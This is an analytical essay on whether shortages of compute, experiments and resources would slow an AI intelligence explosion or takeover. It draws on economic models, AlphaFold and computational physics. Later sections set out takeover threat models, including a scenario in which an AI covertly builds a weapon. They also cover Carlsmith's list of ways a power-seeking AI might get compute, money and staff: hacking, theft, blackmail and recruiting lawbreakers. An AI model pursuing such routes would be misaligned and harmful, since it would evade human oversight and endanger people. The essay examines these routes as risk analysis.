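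Whether this speeds up depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the one before. Since the number of copies also doubles each time, successive doublings take 12, 9, 6.75 and about 5 months. In theory, the company could fit any number of them into 48 months. But if each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, they take 12, 18, 27 and about 40 months, so progress slows down even though AI does all of the research.

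Good skipped this step when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that no explosion would follow if ideas became harder to find too quickly, or if some other input ran short. They ask when AI progress would become a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI systems alone keep speeding it up, without growth in human labour or training compute. Most technologies have fallen well short of this. In industries from farming to computer chips, steady progress has required ever more research effort.

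Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, raised an early version of the objection in reply to Bostrom. Bostrom had described the speed of self-improvement as the effort put into it divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall noted that recalcitrance might also grow in proportion to intelligence. The two would then roughly cancel out, and intelligence would eventually rise by the same amount each year.

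Benthall then asked how a system could get better at prediction, which helps with almost everything else. It could draw more accurate conclusions, up to the limit of what its data allowed, and calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It couldn't intelligently revise the assumptions it held before seeing any data, because it would need data to know which ones to change. Better data would always help, but the system would have to collect them from the outside world. Benthall concluded that such a system would mainly need faster hardware and better data. These limits are real, but he didn't estimate how far AI systems were from reaching them, and a system far from its limits could improve a great deal before it reached them.

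### Why experiments might hold AI back

Researchers usually can't tell by reasoning alone which new training methods will work, so they test them by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and that the rest was used for experiments and other training that never became part of a released model.

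Forethought imagines a sceptic who accepts that AI researchers would use this compute better than people do. The AIs might cancel pointless experiments and design the others well, but eventually there would be few such improvements left to make. Since ideas get harder to find, each advance would take more experiments than the last, while the chips could run only a limited number. Progress would then slow however many AI researchers the company had.

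The research organisation Epoch AI estimated this limit using an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7, taken from American manufacturing. With that value, the production function from the previous section lets AI progress become at most about six times as fast as now. At 0.83, the low end of Forethought's guess for AI research, the maximum is about 32 times as fast.

These ceilings matter more as the amount of thinking grows. With a thousand times as much thinking and the same compute, progress would be about 5 times as fast at Epoch's elasticity, 10 times at 0.83 and 32 times at 1. With 100,000 times as much thinking, it would be about 5.5, 20 and 316 times as fast. Forethought therefore thinks compute is unlikely to stop a software intelligence explosion in its early stages but could well stop it later. Even in the early stages, though, progress would be about three times as fast at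 an elasticity of 1 as at 0.83.

Forethought rejects the manufacturing figure partly because a ceiling of six seems far too low. It cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. With a ceiling of six, human talent alone could reach the limit, and a superhuman AI could add nothing. Eight guesses are weak evidence, and researchers may overrate the importance of good researchers. But AI researchers can save resources in ways that a washing-machine factory can't. A clever researcher can test an idea on a smaller model, stop a failing experiment after an hour, or rewrite the software so that every experiment runs faster.

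Forethought also argues that the objection should focus on how many experiments researchers can run, not how many chips they have. A company whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments of a given kind on the same chips. Some improvements, such as better software for putting an existing model to work, may not need large experiments. The objection succeeds only if limited compute would block every such route to progress, since one open route might be enough.

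A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are almost as large as the biggest training runs, because a method that helps a small model may fail on a large one. Better algorithms don't let a company run more of these experiments, since it will use the same algorithms to make its biggest model more capable. Forethought replies that the biggest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms have kept improving. This reply is less convincing for a single company. A company that spends $100 million training a model can spend another $50 million on 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the size, and it could have run as many experiments of the same relative size when both budgets were a hundred times smaller.

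### What AI companies spend on chips and people

Forethought's note started a dispute over whether this kind of production function fits how AI companies behave. One critic estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown about a hundred-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour had grown perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousand-fold. Companies kept buying more chips as chips got cheaper. If compute and labour were poor substitutes, companies should instead have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips, and researchers should by now be so scarce compared with chips that extra chips would be nearly worthless.

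Another participant replied that compute had also become far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so companies would use more of it per researcher at almost any elasticity. To measure the elasticity, we have to compare the change in quantities with the change in prices. Tom Davidson, who wrote the note, accepted the critic's point about raw compute but thought a version of the argument about large experiments could still hold. If experiments have to grow along with the biggest models, a company needs more and more compute to run the same number of experiments, so we would expect it to keep spending heavily on chips.

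The critic also imagined a company with all of OpenAI's chips, but whose researchers think ten times more slowly and are at best as good as OpenAI's typical technical employee. This company would probably progress much more slowly than OpenAI. It would then be a strange coincidence if better researchers stopped helping at exactly the level of OpenAI's present staff. Davidson considered this probably the strongest argument against the version about large experiments. A sceptic can still answer that the slow researchers would have more chips than they could use, whereas real researchers keep asking for more, which suggests that compute already limits them.

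In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. For each company and year, they estimated the number of employees, their average pay, the price of renting chips and the compute used for research. The more easily chips can replace researchers, the more a company should increase its compute per employee when chips become cheaper relative to pay.

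Their first estimate of the elasticity is 2.58. At that value, a 10 percent rise in pay relative to the price of compute leads a company to use about 28 percent more compute per employee. Compute and researchers would then be such good substitutes that compute would not cap progress. Their second estimate, which counts experiments at the scale of the biggest models instead of raw compute, is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are needed in fixed proportion, so adding more of one without the other would not help.

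The same data can give opposite answers, depending on whether we count compute or experiments. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper and a company starts using a thousand times as much of it per researcher. Measured in compute, the company seems to have made a huge switch from people to chips. But suppose its biggest model now also takes a thousand times as much compute to train, and useful experiments have to grow with it. Then the company is running the same number of experiments per researcher as before, at a hundred times the price each. If it keeps buying them at that price, it apparently can't do without them.

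But the second estimate has a serious weakness, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot. Because one of the two inputs is fixed in advance, the data provide very little evidence of how well the other can replace it.

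The first estimate is also uncertain. It rests on 27 observations, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate fell to 0.89, which is below 1 and so implies a ceiling. With equal weights, that ceiling would be about 325 times the present speed. This would rule out an explosion as they define it mathematically, with growth accelerating without limit, but even a tenth of that speedup would be worrying to live through.

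Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Theoretical work hasn't settled the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour could replace human labour in research but leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for training or experiments stops the process.

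### How much more the same compute yields each year

There has so far been much room for algorithmic progress, which means improving methods so that the same performance takes less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 6 million chip-hours to train this year would take 1 million next year.

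Their estimates across different groups of models run from 1 to 50 times, where 1 would mean no progress. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much a model's score rises with extra compute when the methods stay the same. They credited better algorithms with any rise in the best models' scores that compute couldn't explain.

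The estimate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on which model family Ho and colleagues used. It is a factor of about 5 a year with the first generation of Llama, 4 with the second, and 20 with Llama 3.1. Extra compute raised the scores of the Llama 3.1 models less, so more of the overall improvement is attributed to algorithms. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. Each family also has only four models.

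The sixfold figure is still useful for judging Forethought's forecast. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. It defines such an explosion as a gain made in under a year, without more hardware, that is equivalent to using 100,000 times as much training compute. At sixfold a year, a gain of that size would take more than six years.

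Ho and colleagues also had to assume that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption by training small language models with and without the main inventions of recent years. An earlier study, also led by Ho, had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for an efficiency gain of less than 100 times, even after adding other researchers' estimates for inventions they hadn't tested.

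They found that much of the missing progress came from improvements whose gains grow with scale. Before the transformer, a common design for language models was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. In their smaller training runs, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach the same performance, and in larger ones it needed 29 times as much. Extending this trend to the training runs of 2023, they estimate that the move from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data cut it by another factor of 3.7.

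In total, they reconstruct a gain of about 3,360 times, or nearly 12 doublings. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of those doublings. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest models had only 29 million parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. Their study also leaves out progress since 2023, including models trained to reason at length before answering.

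This dependence on scale makes it hard to separate better algorithms from growing compute. The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year over much the same period. If a method saves more compute in larger runs, its advantage grows every year as runs get larger, which can look like a steady stream of new inventions to someone who sees only the results. The measured rate of progress also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with an extra feature that always halves the compute they need. Their efficiency improves by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers, because that advantage is always twofold.

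If most gains from better algorithms need ever larger training runs, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would make smaller gains than the historical record suggests. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which, once algorithms outgrow the available training compute, further improvements to them do nothing until someone adds chips.

But researchers had growing compute throughout this period, so they had good reason to look for methods that suit large runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI with fixed compute might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university researchers with few chips already do to some extent. The historical record is therefore weaker evidence against a software intelligence explosion than it first appears.

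The same evidence bears on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an invention may look modest at small scale and prove valuable only in runs few companies can afford. However, they detected the transformer's growing advantage with very small models, by comparing several sizes and following the trend. They already knew which invention to examine, but an AI that could do the same with unfamiliar ideas would need far fewer large experiments.

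### A 52-fold speed-up without an explosion

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives the company's own figures on AI's contribution to AI research. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

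Yet Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI probably isn't yet driving a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method. On their model, progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the actual gain is about 9 percent.

The 9 percent figure comes from another of Anthropic's self-reported numbers. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers roughly no advantage in February 2025 and that models have gained 16 points since then, so a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point, compounded. They think the fourfold figure is very likely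 too high, and Anthropic also expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. A twofold gain would be about 4.4 percent per point.

The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Using the sixfold estimate from Ho and colleagues instead, with everything else unchanged, would lower the threshold to about 9 percent, close to the estimated gain. The gain per point has probably also been rising, since the latest models help researchers much more than early ones did. So the calculation is some evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration up to now, but it doesn't show that one is far away.

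The 52-fold result is compatible with this because the test measures only one part of AI research. If the code that AI can speed up accounts for half the cost of developing a model, the company can get at most twice as much for its money, however fast that code becomes. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts it is good at and the remaining parts then limit progress.

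The test also starts from code with a lot of room for improvement, since a person can make it four times as fast in a day. Code that experts have already tuned offers much less. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in 2025, cut the training time of the company's language models by 1 percent. That was useful at Google's scale, and today's systems could no doubt find more, but it is far less than a factor of 52.

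A more direct test uses NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train faster. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the cost of further speed-ups made by people and by AI agents. It estimated from interviews with contributors that each 1 percent speed-up costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare them to apple pickers who quickly take all the fruit within easy reach. However, the agents' results come from a single run, and a more capable model might find harder improvements.

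Anthropic sees signs that its models can do more than carry out other people's plans. Its researchers picked 129 moments when a person had led a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's 64 percent of the time. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, this doesn't show that the model has better judgement overall. But the best model of November 2025 scored only 51 percent on the same test.

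In a larger trial, Claude agents worked on how a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method also didn't work as well on full-sized models, as sceptics of small experiments would expect.

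Anthropic also makes an argument that partly supports the resource objection. It says great ideas are rare in AI research, and progress depends mostly on how quickly researchers can run experiments and how many they can run at once. Anthropic uses this to argue that AI can take over most of the work, since it is already good at running experiments. But if progress depends on the number of experiments, a company with unlimited AI researchers will still want more chips. Anthropic accepts that a shortage of chips or electricity could become the limiting factor, though it doubts that progress will stall.

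A software intelligence explosion would have to happen on the chips available at its start, but real companies keep buying more, so a shortage of compute may only delay them. Better software and more hardware together could speed up progress a great deal, even if neither would be enough alone. In a METR survey from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that the combined growth rate of training compute and algorithmic efficiency would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent.

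If AI progress accelerates, Cunningham and colleagues think it will probably happen first in tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming, games and mathematics. A company's AI might then improve its own training code extremely fast but get better at running a factory no faster than before. This would satisfy only part of the power argument's first premise. It could still be dangerous, because hacking also gives quick, clear feedback, and an AI can practise it on the chips it already has.

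## Calculation and experiment as limits on new technology

An AI that far exceeded people in cognitive ability would still have to turn that ability into power, and it could do so by inventing a technology that nobody else has. Inventors usually spend years building prototypes that fail. An AI that could instead calculate exactly what to build would need far less laboratory work, and people would have little time to notice what it was doing. It would still have to manufacture the result, which takes mining, refining and assembly. titotal, who works in computational physics, argues that for many of the technologies people worry about, the calculations themselves are too large for any computer.

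### Why exact calculation is out of reach

An AI can learn from Wikipedia all the laws of physics that matter for everyday engineering, so the laws themselves aren't the obstacle. For most materials, the important one is the Schrödinger equation, which describes how electrons behave. But every electron affects every other, so a physicist can't solve the equation for one electron at a time and add up the answers.

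The simplest example is a set of particles that can each be in one of two states, such as up or down. Two particles have four possible combinations, three have eight, and n have 2^n. An exact description needs a number for every combination. If a computer can handle at most 50 particles, one twice as powerful can handle 51. Since 2^10 is 1,024, a computer a thousand times as powerful can handle about 60, and one a million times as powerful about 70.

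Electrons in a solid are harder still, because each could be in many places. titotal imagines space as a grid with ten points along each of three dimensions, which gives every electron 1,000 possible positions. The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. They have 1,000^28, or 10^84, combinations of positions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

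### What approximations cost

Physicists therefore solve easier equations that give roughly the right answer. titotal's main example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have. It determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb, so people who design these devices want to predict it.

The most popular method, density functional theory, replaces the joint state of all the electrons with their density, the average number at each point in space. The compute needed for a simple version typically grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so doubling the number of electrons takes eight times as much compute. This version is fast, but it often puts the band gap at half its true size or less. GW, a more accurate method, needs compute that grows with the fourth power, so doubling the number of electrons takes 16 times as much. titotal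 assumes that a supercomputer needs one minute to run the simple method on 100 electrons, and calculates the other times from that figure.

| Electrons | Simple method | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

In a comparison that titotal cites, even GW calculations of the band gap differed from the measured values by 8 percent for diamond and 11 percent for zinc oxide. titotal concludes that no current method can guarantee an answer within 1 percent for an arbitrary material. The comparison dates from 2006, so the best methods may be more accurate now. One reader, a former experimentalist, doubted that physicists would still be using GW for diamond after another century of work. titotal accepts that nobody knows how accurate a practical method could become, but thinks that mathematics sets some limit that no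 intelligence can exceed.

The history of these methods also shows how much a good idea can add. Density functional theory turned a problem with an astronomical number of combinations into one that a computer can solve in minutes, with some loss of accuracy. No affordable increase in computing power could have done the same.

Quantum computers may offer another way around this problem. Their parts obey the same equation as electrons, so in principle n parts could represent n two-state particles without storing 2^n numbers. titotal thinks this might work for some problems in chemistry, but not for many years. An AI that relied on a quantum computer would also need someone to build it.

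### Why experiments remain necessary

Rough calculations are still useful, because researchers can use them to decide which experiments to skip. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate materials for a better solar cell. A quick simulation rules out 90 percent of them, and a slower one rules out 90 percent of the rest. This cuts the experimental work a hundredfold, but a laboratory still has to make and test the remaining ten.

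Calculation also can't supply missing facts. The band gap of a real block of silicon depends on its impurities, temperature and pressure, which someone has to measure. titotal gives the example of an AI that has chatted with an engineer for a week and tries to guess the engineer's password on the first try. If the password is the name a stranger gave the engineer's first cat, the chat contains almost no information about it, so thinking longer about the chat wouldn't help.

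titotal applies all this to a scenario of Yudkowsky's, in which an AI persuades people to assemble microscopic factories for it, and these build a weapon that kills everyone at once. titotal divides the plan into five steps and asks whether an AI could get each one right with almost no testing. Fooling the people involved looks easy. Predicting how the factories would work, or how the weapon would affect every human body in every environment, looks close to impossible. titotal is more than 99 percent confident that at least one step is beyond practical calculation, but admits that most of these guesses fall outside computational physics.

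An AI could still run experiments, but the plan would take much longer. The AI would need premises, staff and a cover story. It would make mistakes, and every test would give someone another chance to notice. titotal therefore suggests monitoring for experiments by AI systems as a safety measure. The need for experiments is a good reply to stories in which everyone dies without warning, but a weaker reply to slower ones. As some of titotal's readers pointed out, an AI could use weapons that already exist, and in a war people might already have put it in charge of armed drones and the factories that make them.

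### Going round a hard problem

Another reader objected that a proof of difficulty applies only to someone who attacks the problem directly. Cryptographers can prove that a cipher is secure under certain assumptions, and attackers then break it by measuring how long the computer takes to run it. Similarly, an AI that couldn't guess the engineer's password could look for a flaw in the software that checks it.

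titotal agreed that hacking would be the smarter method, but complained that "it would think of something else" can defend any claim at all. Suppose someone says that an AI could kill everyone within a minute using gamma rays. A physicist shows that this is impossible, and the first person answers that the AI is much cleverer than the physicist and would find another way. titotal is right that anyone who is confident of catastrophe should be able to describe at least one workable route. But someone who only thinks catastrophe is possible needs much less, and the failure of one elaborate plan says little about simpler ones.

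A problem that is very hard in general can also be easy in the case that matters. No one knows a practical method that finds the shortest route through every large set of addresses. But a fast method guarantees a route at most 50 percent longer than the shortest, and many real towns are much easier than the worst case. A delivery firm can also win a contract with imperfect routes if its rival's are worse.

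Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* reaches a similar position from a more general theory. It argues that many processes are "computationally irreducible", meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to work through every step. In one experiment, Wolfram trained a neural network on 32 million examples from a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule, and asked it to continue new ones. The network did well where the pattern was simple but was usually only roughly right where it was complicated.

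But Wolfram also holds that every irreducible process has "pockets" where shortcuts exist, and that much of science and technology relies on them. Inventors can often choose designs that fall within these pockets. For example, an engineer who can't predict how a heap of rubble will settle can instead build with steel beams, whose behaviour is easy to calculate. Doctors have less choice because they must treat the bodies their patients have. An AI looking for a decisive technology could choose among designs as the engineer does, unless the technology had to work on human bodies or in the open environment.

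### AlphaFold and the experiments behind it

DeepMind's AlphaFold program is the best-known case of AI avoiding an intractable calculation. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain that simulating the physics is very difficult even for proteins of moderate size, partly because it takes too much computation. AlphaFold learned from known structures which chains go with which shapes, so it can predict the final shape without simulating the folding.

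In a 2020 blind test, AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins that experimenters had already worked out but not yet made public. Its median error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. AlphaFold can predict the shape of a chain of 384 amino acids in about a minute on one chip, while finding one structure by experiment can take months or years.

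AlphaFold shows that we can't judge what AI will be able to predict by how hard the underlying equations are. titotal replies that problems in different fields needn't be equally hard. Researchers know the exact equation for electrons, but titotal suspects that for protein folding they had relied partly on rules of thumb, which are easier to improve on. Programs that learn about materials also tend to be trained on the results of density functional theory, so they copy its errors. To do better, they would need more accurate data, most obviously from measurement.

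AlphaFold was trained on a great many experimental measurements. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures, began in 1971 with seven, according to *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk*. *Structural biology* notes that it held more than 170,000 by the time it supplied AlphaFold 2's training data. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB* cites an estimate that reproducing the archive's structures would cost about $19 billion, or about $100,000 each if the archive then held roughly 200,000. Jumper and colleagues report that a training run took about 11 days on 128 processor cores. Even if we add the researchers' pay and many trial runs to the cost of computing, the experiments must have cost far more.

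AlphaFold also used billions of protein sequences, which give the order of a protein's amino acids but not its shape. When two positions tend to change together across related proteins, they are often close together in the folded shape. AlphaFold's accuracy fell substantially when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences, so it may do worse on an invented protein with no relatives in nature.

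Yet other teams had access to the same public archive and did much worse. Jumper and colleagues had a trained version of the program predict shapes for about 350,000 further sequences and kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores. They then trained the program again from scratch on a mixture of these and real structures, which made it considerably more accurate. Decades of experiments had therefore produced a lot of information that nobody had managed to extract from the archive.

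Researchers disagree about how well such programs can predict cases unlike their training data. Newer programs also predict how a protein will bind to other molecules, which matters for designing drugs. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* finds that AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs are more accurate when a test case resembles their training data. In *The LiPP Benchmark Set for Modeling Lipid–Protein Complexes*, AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 47.2 percent of 36 unfamiliar combinations of a protein and a fatty molecule, compared with up to 80.5 percent on a standard set of drug-like molecules.

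*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* is more encouraging. It tested three such programs on molecules that bind to a single enzyme, and the programs could accurately place even molecules unlike those in their training data. AlphaFold 3 put 94 percent of the molecules in the right part of the enzyme, compared with 83 percent for an older method that started from the enzyme's measured shape. But experimenters already knew the structure of this enzyme, so only the molecules were new. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) conclude in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* that the predictions speed up experimental work but don't replace it.

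An AI might therefore make years of progress just by thinking about old results if a field has a large archive of them. Otherwise, somebody has to do the experiments first. Protein scientists took about fifty years to build their archive. An AI with good robots might build one much faster, but it would first have to get the robots.

### Waiting for results

Even an agent that never made a mistake in reasoning would sometimes have to wait. One sceptic, who doubts that intelligence is very useful beyond games like chess, gives an example from particle physics. A laboratory can run only so many experiments a day, and a perfect theorist might have to wait four days for a shipment of the metal niobium, then another month for the money to buy more. As with chip production, this waiting limits the benefit of faster thinking. If waiting takes up a fraction x of a project's time, faster thinking can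 make the project at most 1/x times as fast.

The usual answer is that people overestimate how much experiments and materials limit new technology because they have never seen really effective thinking. A better thinker would choose more informative experiments and so need fewer of them. It could also work on something else while waiting for materials such as niobium. This is plausible, since simulations that screen solar-cell materials already reduce the number of experiments needed, but nobody has measured how many experiments better thinking could save.

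The same sceptic argues that if intelligence were what science lacked, physics should have sped up enormously. The world has hundreds of times as many scientists as in the early twentieth century, yet in their view physics has been fairly stagnant for 70 years, and most of the progress has needed large, expensive machines. But adding more people of similar ability may be very different from having much greater ability. If new ideas are getting harder to find, physics might also have slowed far more without the extra scientists.

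Another of the sceptic's examples seems to support the opposite conclusion. Biologists began using machine learning years after the methods existed, and in one case decades after. The sceptic takes this as a sign that biology could already have been using much better thinking tools and that something else was the real limit. But if useful methods went unused for so long, biologists were getting much less from their data than they could have, and AlphaFold gives some idea of how much they were missing.

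Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI will have to wait for chances to practise, because AI systems become good at what they can practise. They are good at programming because the text of a program is the work itself and the internet is full of programs. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training the chess program AlphaZero on commentary instead of games, and doubts that a system that could perfectly predict the text of a political biography would know how to become president.

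Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. AI researchers working alone in a data centre would have to judge each new model by its test results, and the models might get better at the tests without getting better at the work. For example, Reed says that software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that pass automatic grading on SWE-bench, a programming test.

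Reed also considers how AI companies might avoid the problem. A system that learned from fewer examples would still learn nothing where there were none. A simulated market would have to include what customers want, and nobody knows that until customers choose. An AI might learn on the job, as new employees do, but Reed doubts that researchers in an isolated data centre could tell which learning method was best without a variety of real problems to test the methods on.

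The argument about learning on the job is the least convincing part. People often learn jobs they have never practised, so some skill at learning must carry over between different kinds of problem. A data centre could also provide varied problems from mathematics, games, programming and scientific archives. A learning method that did well on all of these might also do well outside the data centre, though nobody can be sure in advance.

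Reed predicts that superintelligence will come gradually, as companies put AI to work throughout the economy and collect data on the results. Companies are already doing this, and they can pass on what one copy of an AI learns from a customer to every other copy. If Reed is right, people will have more time and can watch AI spread through the economy before it becomes superhuman at most things. But the same spread would give AI systems practice at running companies and influencing people.

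### Mathematics and the laboratory

If experiments and real-world feedback are the main limits, AI should improve fastest in fields that need neither, such as mathematics. Mathematical research takes little besides thought and compute. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a language like Lean, so an AI can find out whether its proof is right without running an experiment.

Better mathematics could also improve calculation in other fields. Density functional theory, for example, began as a theoretical result, and an AI might find a more accurate approximation through similar theoretical work. Researchers would still have to compare the approximation's predictions with measurements before relying on them.

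In a laboratory, an AI may have to rely on people to carry out its advice. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory biology tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and the others with only the internet. Of the people with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. If the groups were about the same size, that is four people against five. The trial found no sign that AI helped novices to finish, but with so few finishers it could easily have missed even a doubling of the success rate.

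The result fits the view that practical skill and experience limit laboratory work more than information does. However, a trial with novices can't settle what later or stronger systems could do. The models were more than a year old by October 2026. The trial also measured what beginners could do with advice, so their clumsiness could hide improvements in that advice. It didn't test an AI working with trained staff or laboratory robots, which would face different limits.

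## How an AI could come by the resources it lacks

The delivery firm is limited to 1,000 parcels a day only while it has ten vans. The resource objection therefore depends on its second claim, that an AI would find it slow and difficult to get more resources. People might give an AI resources because it earns them money. An AI might also persuade people to hand resources over, or take them without asking.

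### The routes and what they cost

Carlsmith lists what a power-seeking AI would want and how it might get each thing. It could get more compute by hacking into computers, or by renting, buying or manufacturing them. It could get money by stealing, investing, selling products and services, or gaining influence over rich people. It could pay people to work for it, including people willing to break the law, or recruit them through promises, persuasion or blackmail. Factories, vehicles and electrical grids that run without human workers would be easier for it to control, and there may be many more of them by the time such an AI exists.

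He says most of these would be expensive or would work only under certain conditions. Chip factories cost billions of dollars. An economy that depends on AI would contain a lot of compute, but many customers would be competing for it. A hacker's success depends on the defences of the time, which will have improved too. Even self-improvement might be expensive. If creating the AI took an enormous training run, creating a better one could take a larger run, unless the methods had become more efficient.

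Carlsmith includes the list partly to show that an AI that seeks power may not get it. He finds it plausible that AI systems will steal money or seize infrastructure, and that people will contain the damage and then respond with product recalls, laws and international agreements. But he also says that an AI could gain power mainly by peaceful means, by selling things that people want.

Resources gained by one route can also help an AI gain more by another. Suppose an AI rents a server for $1,000 a month, and the copy running on it earns $1,100. If the AI spends all its income on servers, the number of copies grows by 10 percent a month and doubles about every seven months. If each copy earns only $900, the business shrinks until it closes. A small difference in earnings therefore determines whether the AI accumulates resources. Earnings per copy would also fall as more copies competed for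 the same customers, and the AI would need money to rent the first server.

### When gaining power costs resources

The economist Joshua Gans models this problem of getting started in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). In his "jungle" economy, any agent can take everything from a weaker one. An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible begins with no resources and no strength, and it needs resources to become stronger.

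Suppose 100 owners, ranked from weakest to strongest, have 100 units of resources each. The AI must use 2 units to become strong enough to rob the weakest owner, another 4 to rob the next, another 6 for the one after that, and so on. Robbing the fiftieth owner takes 100 units, which is all the AI would gain, so it has no reason to go further and the stronger half of the owners keep what they have. If the amount instead starts at half a unit and rises by half a unit each time, robbing the strongest owner takes only 50 units, so the AI robs them all. Gans's general condition is similar. The AI ends up with everything if the next owner's resources are always worth more than the strength needed to take them.

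The AI must also use resources it has already taken for each step. With none, it can't cover even the first 2 units, so it never gains any unless the first step is free. Gans notes that philosophers usually fill this gap by supposing the AI can persuade people or trade with them. In this part of the model, a shortage of resources stops the AI only if nobody helps it start or if the resources needed for strength exceed the gains. The model also rules out alliances. This helps the AI because the owners can't join forces against it, but it also prevents the AI from recruiting some owners to fight the others.

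Gans then reaches a much more reassuring result by assuming that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining strength requires an AI that specialises in gaining strength. This specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would take its resources to become stronger still, so no paperclips would be made. The paperclip AI therefore never switches the specialist on, for the same reason that people should hesitate to switch on the paperclip AI. It remains weak and can get resources only through voluntary trade.

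In this result, the AI holds back because it can't trust what it would create, and scarcity plays almost no part. That follows from the assumption that the AI can't gain strength by itself. Gans acknowledges that if a single AI can improve itself and keep its original goals, the result fails and the AI may take everything. He leaves it to AI researchers and philosophers to work out which is more likely. The result also assumes that the AI is clever enough to foresee the danger. A less careful AI might build the specialist anyway, as people might.

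### What people hand over

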